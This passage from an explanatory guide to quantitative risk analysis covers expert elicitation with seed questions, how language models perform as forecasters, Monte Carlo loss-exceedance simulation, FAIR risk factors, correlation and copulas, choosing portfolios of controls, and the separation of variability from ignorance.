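Weights based on the seed questions will do well on those same questions, so a fair test has to use others. The answers to the study's main questions seldom become known, because experts are usually asked about things nobody can measure. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and scored the result on the rest, repeating the test for every possible split. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weighting did better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result at least this strong would be about one in five million.

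The gain from performance weighting came from narrower distributions. On questions not used to set the weights, its accuracy score averaged 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weighting, where perfect calibration would average 0.5. An organisation that worries mainly about missing a disaster might prefer the wider ranges that equal weighting gives. Cooke also helped to carry out the comparison, and it uses the product of accuracy and informativeness, which the method is designed to maximise. A test on a different measure is therefore more persuasive. The scores don't directly reward a median close to the truth, yet performance weighting also gave medians with smaller errors. Averaging the experts' medians gave an error 1.65 times as large, and the median of the equally weighted distribution gave an error 1.46 times as large.

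Earlier tests were less favourable to performance weighting. Colson and Cooke recount that Robert Clemen found it did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended the analysis to 40. These tests removed one seed question at a time. Colson and Cooke object that this is biased against performance weighting, because removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight in predicting the answer to that same question.

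Cooke and colleagues also tested whether experts differ in accuracy or some were just lucky. For each of 49 studies, they randomly shuffled the answers to each question among the panel members 1,000 times. If the differences were due to luck, the real panel's average accuracy score would be in the top 5% of the shuffled panels' averages in about two or three studies, but it was in the top 5% in 20.

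Seed questions can mislead if their answers share a cause. In one study of political violence, eight of the 21 seed questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. An unexpected worldwide surge would make an expert wrong on all eight, but the usual score would count this as eight separate mistakes. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) found in simulations that the score can reject up to 68% of well-calibrated experts in a test meant to reject 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, although these estimates depend on how one models the connections between questions.

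The simplest correction divides T by the factor by which the questions overlap. If ten questions carry only as much information as five independent ones, expert B's score rises from 0.014 to 0.15, and the evidence against B is no longer strong. The correction makes the scores reflect the evidence more accurately, but it didn't improve the combined forecasts in Calleo's simulations. Dropping the cut-off, which tends to give nearly all the weight to one or two experts, did improve them. Performance weights without a cut-off had errors 13% to 19% lower than equal weights, while performance weights with a cut-off did little or no better than equal weights.

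Finding good seed questions takes close knowledge of the subject, and teams often spend longer agreeing on the best set than writing them, as happened in a 2018 study of ice sheets. That effort is reasonable for a dam or a vaccine programme. A company with 200 entries in its risk register will usually do better to average its experts' distributions with equal weights and use seed questions only for its few largest risks.

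### Overconfidence and training

Most experts do badly on seed questions. About three-quarters of the 530 experts in Cooke and colleagues' data had an accuracy score below 0.05. Shared causes among the questions explain only some of these low scores. Calleo re-scored 453 experts from an overlapping group of older and newer studies, counting each set of questions as half its actual number, and 53% still scored below 0.05. Bias can also produce a low score, but the most common complaint about experts' intervals is that they are too narrow. This narrowness matters most for the tail, as the data breach example showed.

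Training can help, and the best evidence comes from forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Chang and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to a short course in probabilistic reasoning or to no training. The volunteers then gave probabilities for events such as a Russian missile test before a certain date. The team measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened:

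Brier score = Σ (pₖ − oₖ)²,

where pₖ is the probability given to outcome k, and oₖ is 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a confident wrong one scores 2. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 if it happens and 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.5.

The course took less than an hour and improved the average score in all four years. The reported improvement was 6% to 11%, although the detailed results show 12% in the second year. In the first year, the trained group averaged 0.38 and the untrained group 0.42 (lower scores are better). In the last year, trained forecasters also recorded which principles they had used, and the forecasts that relied on comparison classes were the most accurate. Forecasters were not randomly assigned to use that principle, so those who used it may simply have been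 better forecasters.

These results concern the probabilities of events. When people estimate a range for a loss, the typical mistake is to make it too narrow, and a lower Brier score doesn't show that they have stopped doing so. Hubbard trains people to estimate intervals. They give 90% intervals for batches of quiz questions, see how many contain the answer, and try again with techniques such as the equivalent bet. Hubbard reports that most people are close to calibrated after about half a day. This evidence comes from his own courses, and it doesn't show whether people who learn to give wide enough ranges for historical dates will also do so for the cost of a breach. An organisation can test this by asking staff for intervals on its past projects and losses, with the answers hidden.

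Subject expertise may improve forecasts less than one would think. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared specialists with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

### Language models as experts

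Language models can answer hundreds of questions in minutes, which makes them attractive substitutes for experts. The best systems now estimate the probabilities of events about as well as the best people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024, a caveat the institute had itself listed. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a live contest, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance.

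Language models tend to be overconfident when they give intervals. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models to estimate statistics such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models' 95% intervals contained the truth only 9% to 44% of the time. Larger models did better, but more reasoning effort did not consistently help. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) found that 99% intervals for rough numerical estimates contained the answer 65% of the time.

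Forecasts of real quantities came closer to the target coverage. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions, and no model's intervals contained the answer 90% of the time. The best of the 11 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 79.1%, according to ScienceToStartup (2026). Coverage was worse for larger quantities, which is a bad sign for estimates of large losses. Newer models have since replaced the ones in these tests and may do better, but good scores on forecasting events are not evidence that their intervals for quantities have improved.

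Unlike a person's overconfidence, a model's is easy to measure in bulk and correct. Hobor and colleagues used 30% of the questions to find out how far the intervals had to stretch. If a model's estimate is y and its interval has width w, the new interval is

y ± q × w,

where q is large enough for about 95% of the known answers to fall inside. On the remaining questions, most of the stretched intervals came close to 95% coverage. The guarantee holds only if new questions resemble the ones used to set q, and an unprecedented loss may not resemble anything with a known answer.

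It is safer to use a language model as one expert among several. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) recommends putting simulated experts through a structured process such as Delphi, like human ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) weights a group of models by how well they answer Cooke's seed questions, and finds that the weights help most when some of the models are unreliable. Asking one model to play ten experts is much less useful. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) warns that simulated answers can exaggerate agreement and play down disputes. An analyst who averaged ten such answers would get a narrow distribution and could easily mistake it for a consensus.

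## How does simulation combine many uncertain risks?

A manufacturer has three risks in its register and treats them as independent. It models each loss with a lognormal distribution, fitted to the 90% interval using the formulas given earlier.

| Risk | Chance per year | 90% interval for the loss | Mean loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data breach | 10% | $0.1m to $10m | $2.7m | $0.27m |
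| Factory fire | 2% | $5m to $50m | $20.2m | $0.40m |
| Machine breakdown | 50% | $0.05m to $0.5m | $0.2m | $0.10m |

By simple arithmetic, the expected losses add up to $0.77m a year, and the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.5, or 56%. The chance of losing more than $10m in a year is harder to find, because a fire, a breach or a combination of smaller losses could exceed that amount, and no simple formula gives the distribution of a sum of lognormal losses. Adding up the 95th percentiles of the three losses doesn't work either. They total $60.5m, but the company would lose that much in fewer than one year in 1,000.

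### Simulating a year 10,000 times

Monte Carlo simulation replaces the missing formula with a large number of imaginary years:

1. For each risk, draw a random number between 0 and 1. The event happens if the number is below its probability.
2. For each event that happens, draw a loss from its distribution. For a lognormal loss, draw z from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and calculate exp(μ + σz).
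3. Add up the losses to get the total for the year.
4. Repeat the first three steps 10,000 times.
5. Sort the totals from largest to smallest. The share of years with a total above any amount is the estimated chance of losing more than that amount.

In one simulated year, the random numbers might be 0.07 for the breach, 0.64 for the fire and 0.31 for the breakdown. The first is below 0.10 and the third is below 0.50, so the company has a breach and a breakdown but no fire. A breach with a z of 0.8 costs exp(0 + 1.4 × 0.8), or $3.1m. A breakdown with a z of −0.5 costs $0.11m, so the year's total is $3.2m. If an event could happen several times a year, the computer would first draw the number of events, for example from a Poisson distribution, and then a separate loss for each.

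Plotting the sorted totals gives the loss exceedance curve. About 44% of years cost more than $0.1m, 7.4% more than $1m and 2.0% more than $10m. The 100th largest of the 10,000 totals, which estimates the 99th percentile, is about $19m. With only three risks, a reader can check the 2.0% figure by hand. A fire has a 74% chance of costing more than $10m and a breach has a 5% chance, so the yearly chance is roughly 2% × 74% + 10% × 5%, or 2.0%. With 50 risks, there are too many combinations to check by hand, but the computer follows the same five steps.

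### Comparing the curve with a risk appetite

A risk appetite is the amount of risk an organisation is willing to accept. Krisper describes it as a distribution, such as the losses the organisation would tolerate with probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. An analyst can then draw it on the same chart as the loss exceedance curve. Mullins, in *Inherent and Residual Risk Simulation*, adapts a cybersecurity model by Hubbard and Richard Seiersen that draws three curves: the risk without protective measures, the risk with them, and the risk the organisation tolerates.

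Suppose the manufacturer's board accepts the chances in the second column below. The last two columns show the effect of two possible controls, one that halves the chance of a fire and one that halves the chance of a breach.

| Loss in a year | Highest chance the board accepts | Chance now | With half the chance of a fire | With half the chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $1m | 10% | 7.4% | 6.5% | 4.8% |
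| Over $10m | 1.5% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Over $20m | 1% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Over $50m | 0.2% | 0.13% | 0.08% | 0.11% |

The company's risk exceeds its appetite only at $10m. Of the fire and breach controls, only the fire control brings the risk back within appetite, although the breach control does more to prevent losses over $1m. The fire control also saves more on average, $0.20m a year against $0.13m. Halving the chance of a breakdown would save $0.05m a year and leave the chance of losing over $10m at 2.0%.

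The people who run the organisation have to set its risk appetite. The Open Group distinguishes capacity for loss, which is how much an organisation can lose and stay solvent, from tolerance for loss, which is how much its managers are willing to risk. Capacity is largely a matter of fact, but managers choose their tolerance, and those at a rich bank may choose a low one because of its customers or regulators. Krisper concedes that the threshold is arbitrary in quantitative methods too. A director can still argue about whether a 1.5% chance of losing $10m is acceptable, but would find it hard to argue about whether 12 points should count as red.

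In *From Measurement to Management*, Freund (2024) suggests offering directors several loss thresholds, from 0.01% to 1% of revenue, with the chance of exceeding each. Freund, who worked for a seller of cyber risk products, gives the example of a company with $4.49 billion in revenue that picks a threshold of roughly 0.1%, or $5 million. The company's average loss is $8.56 million, so it should either spend more on security or admit that it accepts more risk than it claimed.

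An average can hide a ruinous loss, but Freund also uses the upper end of the curve to plan insurance and reserves. The example company is insured for losses between $5m and $50m and has a 1% chance of losing more than $80m. If it lost $80m in a year, it would have to pay the first $5m and the last $30m itself.

Freund also describes curves of annualised losses, meaning each loss multiplied by its frequency. A $50m fire with a 2% chance per year then appears as $1m. This helps with budgeting because it spreads the cost of rare events over many years, but the manufacturer would still lose $50m if the fire happened. A curve meant to show whether a company can survive a bad year has to use the full losses.

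### Breaking a risk into frequency and magnitude

Where does a figure such as a 10% chance of a breach come from? Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method used mainly in information security, breaks it into smaller quantities that may be easier to estimate. The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". Loss event frequency is how often a harmful event happens, and loss magnitude is how much it costs. Here is how an analyst might break down the manufacturer's data breach, using averages:

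| Factor | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Contact frequency | How often attackers reach the system | 40 a year |
| Probability of action | Chance that an attacker who reaches it attacks | 10% |
| Threat event frequency | Number of attacks | 40 × 10% = 4 a year |
| Susceptibility | Chance that an attack succeeds | 2.5% |
| Loss event frequency | Number of successful attacks | 4 × 2.5% = 0.1 a year |
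| Primary loss | Direct cost, such as repairs and lost production | $0.6m |
| Secondary loss event frequency | Chance that customers, regulators or others react | 30% |
| Secondary loss magnitude | Cost of their reaction, such as fines and lost sales | $7m |
| Loss magnitude | Average cost of a successful attack | $0.6m + 30% × $7m = $2.7m |

Susceptibility is the newer name for what the Open Group standard calls vulnerability. An analyst can estimate it by comparing the attackers' skill with the strength of the defences, both measured in percentiles of all attackers. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) gives the example of attackers between the 50th and 75th percentiles and a control that resists attackers up to somewhere between the 70th and 90th. In a simulation, the computer draws one value from each range and counts the attack as successful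 if the attacker's value is higher.

If every value in each range is equally likely, attacks succeed 2.5% of the time, because an attacker has a 20% chance of being above the 70th percentile and, if so, a 12.5% chance of beating the control. An analyst who used only the midpoints would compare an attacker at 62.5 with a control at 80 and conclude that no attack succeeds.

This step is weak because nobody can measure an attacker's percentile. The FAIR Institute itself calls it an abstract measurement instead of an empirical one, so the 2.5% may be no better than a direct guess. A company that has recorded 200 attacks and five breaches can just divide five by 200. The Open Group advises analysts to start with the highest factor in the tree that they can estimate well and to go deeper only if that estimate is too vague for the decision. Extra layers can add abstraction without improving the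 result.

Splitting a risk into factors helps in comparing controls, since each control acts on a particular factor. The Open Group distinguishes controls that keep attackers away, deter them, resist them or limit the damage. A firewall reduces contact with attackers, visible monitoring makes them less likely to act, stronger passwords reduce susceptibility to attack, and backups reduce the size of the loss rather than its frequency.

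Two controls that save the same amount on average can have different effects on the largest losses. Halving the number of breaches and halving the cost of every breach both halve the expected loss. But halving the number cuts the yearly chance of a breach costing over $10m from 0.5% to 0.25%, while halving the cost cuts it to 0.16%, because only the 1.6% of breaches that would have cost over $20m still exceed $10m.

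### Sampling error and bad inputs

A second simulation with new random numbers will give slightly different results. If the true probability is p and the computer simulates n years, the standard error of the estimate is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

For a probability of 2% and 10,000 simulated years, the standard error is 0.14 percentage points, so about 95% of runs will give an estimate between 1.7% and 2.3%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many years. Rare losses need the most years to estimate well. In 10,000 years, only about 13 will have a loss over $50m, and the standard error of that 0.13% estimate is more than a quarter of its value.

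Sampling error can also hide the effect of a control. A control that halves the chance of a breach lowers the chance of losing over $10m by about 0.26 percentage points. If the analyst simulates the company with and without the control in two separate runs of 10,000 years, the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.19 points, so the control could appear to do nothing or to increase the risk. Using the same random numbers in both runs removes most of this noise, because the runs then differ only in years when the control prevented a breach.

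Sampling error is easy to reduce, since simulating a million years of a small register takes seconds. Errors in the inputs are a harder problem. If the true chance of a fire is 4% instead of 2%, the chance of losing over $10m is 3.5%. A million-year simulation that wrongly assumed 2% would put the chance of that loss at 2.0%, which is far too low, despite a standard error of only 0.014 percentage points.

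Poor inputs to a simulation produce poor results, which Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe as "garbage in, garbage out" in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. Simulation works out what the stated uncertainties imply, but it can't supply facts that the assessors didn't have, so the paper's claim that simulation can compensate for scarce data is too generous. The Open Group warns that results can't be more precise than the inputs, so a report based on rough estimates should give "about 2%" and omit the software's extra decimals.

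### Which inputs matter?

Sensitivity analysis measures how much the result changes when an input changes. The simplest version moves one input at a time from a low value to a high one and keeps the others at their best estimates. Suppose the manufacturer's assessors think the chance of a fire could be from 1% to 4%, a breach from 5% to 20%, and a breakdown from 30% to 70%.

| Input changed | Chance of any loss | Expected loss | Chance of losing over $10m |
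|---|---|---|---|
| Fire, 1% to 4% | 55% to 57% | $0.57m to $1.18m | 1.3% to 3.5% |
| Breach, 5% to 20% | 53% to 61% | $0.64m to $1.04m | 1.8% to 2.5% |
| Breakdown, 30% to 70% | 38% to 74% | $0.73m to $0.81m | 2.0% to 2.0% |

Breakdowns largely determine whether the company has any loss but have almost no effect on whether it has a huge one. An analyst therefore has to choose which result to study before asking which inputs matter. A tornado chart shows one column of such a table as horizontal bars, with the widest at the top.

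The next step is to check whether any value in an input's range would change the decision. The board accepts a 1.5% chance of losing over $10m. If the chance of a fire is really below about 1.3%, the company is already within that limit and may not need the fire control, so an engineer's inspection could be worth paying for. No value in the range for breaches would bring the company within the limit, so further research on breaches wouldn't change this decision. The same method can settle disagreements between analysts about an input. The Open Group suggests running the analysis with each analyst's figure to see if the results differ much.

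Changing one input at a time can miss the effect of several changing together. Suppose a fire spreads only if both the alarm and the sprinklers fail, and each has a 1% chance of failing independently. Raising either chance to 10% increases the chance that both fail from 0.01% to 0.1%. Raising both to 10% increases it to 1%, a far larger increase than the two separate increases combined. An analyst can capture such effects by varying all the inputs together and measuring how strongly each one is related to the result. For independent risks, one such measure is each risk's share of the variance of the yearly loss. The fire accounts for 73% of the manufacturer's variance, the breach for 27% and the breakdown for about 0.1%, although breakdowns make up 13% of its expected loss.

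A low risk figure can also depend on a single control or on attacks staying rare. The Open Group calls a risk "fragile" if attacks are frequent and only one control prevents losses, and "unstable" if losses are rare only because attacks are rare. A database administrator who could steal everything but doesn't want to is an unstable risk. An analyst can add these labels to a loss exceedance curve as a warning, and can estimate the possible losses in dollars by rerunning the simulation without the control or with frequent attacks.

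### When events happen together

So far the manufacturer's risks have been independent. Dependence means that learning one uncertain quantity changes the probabilities of another. Suppose a hospital has two emergency generators, each with a 10% chance of failing in a power cut. If the failures are independent, both generators fail in 1% of power cuts. If any fault that stops one also stops the other, both fail in 10%. If one can fail only when the other works, they never fail together. For two events with probabilities p and q, the chance of both lies between these limits:

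max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p, q).

As with the ten sites that shared control software, the average is the same however the failures are related, here 0.2 failed generators per power cut. The chance that at least one generator fails is 20% minus the chance that both do, so it is 19% if the failures are independent and 10% if they always coincide. A hospital that can run on one generator loses backup power only if both fail, and the two separate probabilities show only that the chance of this is between 0 and 10%.

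Correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly two quantities move together, from −1 to 1. For two events,

P(both) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p) q(1 − q)).

For the generators, the chance of a double failure is 1% + ρ × 9%, so a correlation of 0.5 raises it from 1% to 5.5%. The correlation here can't be lower than −0.11, because the chance would then be negative. Analysts who ask experts for correlations between rare events need to know about this kind of limit, because an answer of −0.5 would be impossible.

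### Common causes

Modeling the cause of the dependence is often easier than estimating a correlation. Suppose both generators draw on one fuel tank, and there is a 5% chance that contaminated fuel stops both. With clean fuel, each generator has a 5.3% chance of failing independently, so its overall chance of failing is 5% + 95% × 5.3%, or about 10%. The chance that both fail is 5% + 95% × 5.3% × 5.3%, or about 5.3%, which is more than five times the 1% chance if two generators with the same overall failure rate failed independently.

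To simulate this, the computer first draws whether the fuel is contaminated and then draws whether each generator fails. A correlation of 0.47 between the generators would give the same 5.3% chance of a double failure, but it wouldn't show how to reduce that chance. The model with the fuel tank shows that testing the fuel would remove the shared cause and reduce the chance to 0.3%.

A Bayesian network extends this approach to many events. It is a diagram in which arrows run to each event from its direct causes, and each event has a table of its probabilities for every combination of those causes. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack whose chance of success depends on both the attacker's resources and the target's weaknesses. They value these networks for making assumptions visible, but warn that the arrows are a strong assumption that is hard to check. If an analyst leaves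 out the fuel tank that the generators share, their failures will also be independent in a Bayesian network.

### Linking the sizes of losses with copulas

Sometimes two losses tend to be large together and nobody can list all the reasons. A copula is a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one. If F₁(x) is the probability that the first loss is at most x, and F₂(y) the probability that the second is at most y, then the probability that both are true is

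F(x, y) = C(F₁(x), F₂(y)),

where C is the copula. This allows an analyst to estimate each loss separately and choose the dependence between them afterwards. For independent losses, C simply multiplies its two inputs.

The most familiar version, the Gaussian copula, is easy to simulate. Take the fines and the lost sales after a data breach. The computer draws two independent numbers, z₁ and e, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and calculates

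z₂ = ρz₁ + √(1 − ρ²) e,

which has a correlation of ρ with z₁. It then finds the percentile of z₁ and takes the fine at that percentile of the fines distribution, and does the same with z₂ and the lost sales. If z₁ is at its 90th percentile, the fine is too. Each loss keeps the distribution its assessors chose, whatever ρ is.

With ρ = 0.5, the chance that both losses exceed their 95th percentiles is 1.2%, compared with 0.25% if they were independent. But the same correlation can produce very different behaviour at the extremes. Under the Gaussian copula with ρ = 0.5, if the fine exceeds its 99.9th percentile, the chance that the lost sales also exceed their 99.9th percentile is about 5%, and this chance shrinks towards zero at more extreme percentiles. Another kind, the t copula, occasionally multiplies both draws by the same large random number. With the same ρ and three degrees of freedom,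 a setting that makes shared extremes common, the chance never drops below about 31%.

An analyst therefore needs to know more than a correlation to estimate the chance of two disasters at once, and data on joint disasters are scarcer than data on single ones. Touzet and colleagues list the method's main drawbacks as the difficulty of choosing the right copula and the advanced mathematics. An analyst can try two or three copulas to see whether the choice changes the result, as with the shape of a single distribution. An analyst who can't defend any of them can calculate limits that hold for every possible dependence, such as the 0 to 10% range for the generators.

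### How much does independence distort a result?

In FAIR's standard documents, The Open Group states that the risk factors are "independently identically distributed". Attacks per year and dollars can't have identical distributions, but the assumption of independence has practical consequences. The Open Group also treats the different forms of loss from an event, such as fines and damage to reputation, as independent.

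This is hard to reconcile with the standard's own account of how losses arise, in which customers and regulators react to the same breach and losses accumulate until the organisation fails, as happened to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002. Suppose fines and lost sales each have a 5% chance of exceeding $5m. The chance that both do is 0.25% if they are independent, but could be close to 5% if the most serious breaches cause both. Touzet and colleagues point out that an attacker whose first 100 attempts fail will use what those failures revealed to design the next attempt, so treating attempts as independent underestimates the chance of an eventual breach.

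Dependence between risks doesn't always change the result much. Suppose the manufacturer's fires happen only in years with a data breach, because hackers start them by tampering with the machines. A fire and a breach would then occur together in 2% of years instead of 0.2%. Yet the chance of losing over $10m would rise only from 2.0% to 2.1%, since most fires cost more than $10m on their own. Dependence matters most when a company can afford each of several similar-sized losses but not their sum. For example, say two events each have a 10% chance of happening in a given year and each cost $6m. A company with $10m in reserve would go bankrupt in 1% of years if the events were independent and in 10% if they always coincided.

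### Choosing a set of measures

Organisations usually turn a risk assessment into a priority list and fund measures from the top until the money runs out. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, argues that this can't be relied on to reduce risk as much as possible when the effects of the measures are uncertain and correlated, as they often are. The best set depends on how the measures work together, which a list ignores because it ranks each one separately.

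Suppose half of the attacks on a company come by email and half use stolen passwords, and any successful attack costs $6m. The company can choose among three measures that cost the same. An email filter stops all email attacks but no password attacks, and a login check does the reverse. A monitoring service stops two-thirds of each kind.

| Measures bought | Attacks stopped | Average loss per attack |
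|---|---|---|
| Email filter | 50% | $3m |
| Login check | 50% | $3m |
| Monitoring | 67% | $2m |
| Monitoring and either of the others | 83% | $1m |
| Email filter and login check | 100% | $0 |

The company should buy monitoring if it can afford only one measure, and the filter and login check if it can afford two. No priority list is right for both budgets, because a list that puts monitoring first for the smaller budget also includes it in the larger one. The filter and the login check work well together because their successes are perfectly negatively correlated, so whenever one fails, the other works. If each instead stopped a random half of all attacks, independently of the other, the two together would stop only 75%. Monitoring plus either one would then be the best pair, and a priority list would be right for both budgets.

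Replacing ratings with dollars doesn't solve this problem, because the table's ranking is misleading even though the expected losses are correct. Cox recommends portfolio optimisation, which compares whole sets of measures. He says the scoring systems used in homeland security, environmental protection and information security generally don't use correlations or spread investments well.

Priority lists are still good enough for many organisations. Keisler and Linkov (2011), in *Managing a portfolio of risks*, consider it reasonable to rank measures by value per dollar if they interact only by competing for the same money. Suppose one measure prevents fires, another prevents thefts, and the company cares only about expected loss. The expected savings then add up, even if they are correlated. A company worried about bankruptcy can't ignore correlation, because two risks that are acceptable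 separately may be ruinous together. Ranking can also fail when measures have large, indivisible costs. With a $100,000 budget, a $60,000 measure that saves $90,000 has the best ratio, but two $50,000 measures that save $70,000 each would save more in total.

Keisler and Linkov also point out that a set of protective measures with highly variable benefits can be desirable, even though investors usually prefer steady returns. Sprinklers, for example, save nothing in most years and a great deal in the year of a fire. Because that benefit comes when the company's other results are at their worst, it makes the company's total losses less variable.

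An analyst can compare sets of measures directly by running the simulation once for each set, with the same random numbers, and picking the set with the best loss exceedance curve for its cost. If there are three measures and the budget covers two, this takes three runs. Twenty measures can form more than a million sets, so the analyst needs a search method that doesn't try them all and an exact definition of "best". Keisler and Linkov note that stakeholders often struggle to agree on one.

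## What if a single distribution claims more than anyone knows?

Suppose a town of 10,000 people gets its water from a polluted well, and an analyst puts the chance that a resident takes in a harmful dose at 5%. Perhaps 500 people drink far more water than the rest and are certain to exceed the safe dose. Or perhaps everyone drinks the same amount, and there is a 5% chance that the chemical is toxic enough to harm all 10,000. The expected number of victims is 500 either way, but the town should respond differently. In the first case it could give bottled water to the 500 people who drink the most, while in the second a laboratory study of the chemical's toxicity would be more useful.

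### Variability and ignorance

Variability means differences between people, places or years. Ignorance means not knowing something that has a definite answer, such as how toxic a chemical is. The technical names are aleatory uncertainty for variability and epistemic uncertainty for ignorance (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003, *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures*). More research can reduce ignorance, but it can only describe variability more accurately. The National Academies' *Uncertainty and Variability*, a review of how the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses risks, adds that knowing the variability lets a regulator protect the people at greatest risk instead of the average person.

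Some theorists reject the distinction. In their view, every probability expresses somebody's uncertainty, so its source makes no difference. They can still handle the polluted well correctly if they use a joint distribution for all 10,000 residents, which would show whether people will be harmed together or separately. Reducing that distribution to a single figure of 5% per resident would be a mistake because it loses this information.

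### A family of risk curves

Kaplan and Garrick separate variability from ignorance with their "probability of frequency". They imagine running a plant a huge number of times and recording how often losses exceed each amount. This would produce one risk curve, which describes the variability. Nobody has run the experiment, so the analyst assigns a probability to each curve it might produce. The result is a family of curves, and their spread shows the analyst's ignorance.

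Take the manufacturer's factory fire, which has a 90% interval of $5m to $50m for the loss. Suppose the engineers are no longer willing to say that a fire happens in 2% of years. They give the frequency a lognormal distribution with a 90% interval of 0.5% to 8%. An analyst can then run two loops of simulation, one inside the other:

1. In the outer loop, draw one possible frequency, such as 3.1%.
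2. In the inner loop, simulate 10,000 years with that frequency and record the loss exceedance curve.
3. Repeat both steps 1,000 times to get 1,000 curves.
4. For each loss, sort the 1,000 frequencies of exceeding it and read off the percentiles.

With enough simulated years, the yearly frequencies are:

| Loss from a fire | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
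| Over $10m | 0.4% | 1.5% | 2.1% | 5.9% |
| Over $20m | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 2.9% |
| Over $50m | 0.03% | 0.10% | 0.14% | 0.40% |

The engineers are 95% confident that fires costing over $10m happen in no more than 5.9% of years. The column of means is the single curve that an ordinary simulation would give. At $10m, the mean is above the 1.5% that the board accepts, but there is about an even chance that the true frequency is below that limit. The inner loop has to be long, because sampling error would otherwise spread the curves apart and be mistaken for the engineers' uncertainty about the true frequency.

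Aven (2010) works through a similar calculation for a liquefied natural gas plant near Stavanger, Norway. The yearly chance of at least one death among the public is the frequency of leaks, times the chance that the gas doesn't ignite immediately, times the chance that it ignites later. The illustrative best guesses are 0.5%, 70% and 20%, which multiply to 0.07%. Drawing each factor from a range 1,000 times gave a 44% probability that the true figure was between 0.04% and 0.07%. Aven still recommended leaving out the extra layer, because its main benefit is that analysts can update the frequencies as data arrive, and the authorities needed the assessment for a single decision.

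### False confidence from harmless assumptions

The nested simulation still needs a distribution for every unknown frequency. Ferson and Ginzburg (1996), in *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability*, agree that analysts should treat the two kinds of uncertainty separately, but object that nested simulation often requires assumptions nobody can justify.

Suppose a project has ten costs, and the analyst knows only that each is between 0 and $1m. The total could be anything from 0 to $10m. The analyst enters ten independent uniform distributions into a simulation because that seems the most neutral choice. The total has a mean of $5m and a standard deviation of √(10/12), or $0.91m, so it has a 90% chance of being between about $3.5m and $6.5m. The chance that it exceeds $8m is one in 3,600.

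The analyst has learned nothing about the costs, so this confidence comes entirely from the assumptions. Independence makes high costs cancel out low ones. If a common cause made all ten costs equal, each could still be uniform, but the chance of a total above $8m would be 20%. Other forms of dependence could raise the chance of reaching $8m to 40%. Without the assumption that each cost is uniform, that chance could be 100%. Adding more unknown costs makes the problem worse. With 100 of them, the possible total runs from 0 to $100m, but the simulation puts 90% of the probability between $45m and $55m.

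Even with good data on each input, a single distribution for the result can imply more knowledge than anyone has. Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, multiplies two lognormal quantities with known distributions, one with a median of 2 and the other with a median of 5. If they are independent, the probability that the product exceeds 14 is 6.5%. If nobody knows how they are related, that probability could be anywhere from 0 to 25%.

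Analysts often try to cover such cases by rerunning the simulation with different correlations. In this example, the usual method reaches only 13%, even with a perfect correlation. The worst case pairs very high values of one quantity with moderately high values of the other, so that as many products as possible end up just above 14.

### Intervals and probability boxes

Interval analysis avoids these assumptions by calculating only with limits. For positive quantities, the rules are

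[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] × [c, d] = [ac, bd].

Ferson asked the members of a mailing list for risk analysts what they could say about the product of two numbers, one between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5. About two-thirds of the 55 who replied gave the interval 0.06 to 0.2. Nearly a third wanted to use probabilities, mostly by simulating two uniform distributions. That simulation gives only a 2.6% chance that the product is above 0.18, although the stated ranges allow the product to be 0.2 every time.

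Interval analysis can also give limits that are too wide. If a share x of attacks succeeds, the share that fails is 1 − x, and the two always add up to 1. But if x is between 0.2 and 0.4, adding the intervals for x and 1 − x gives 0.8 to 1.2, because the rule for addition treats the two shares as unrelated.

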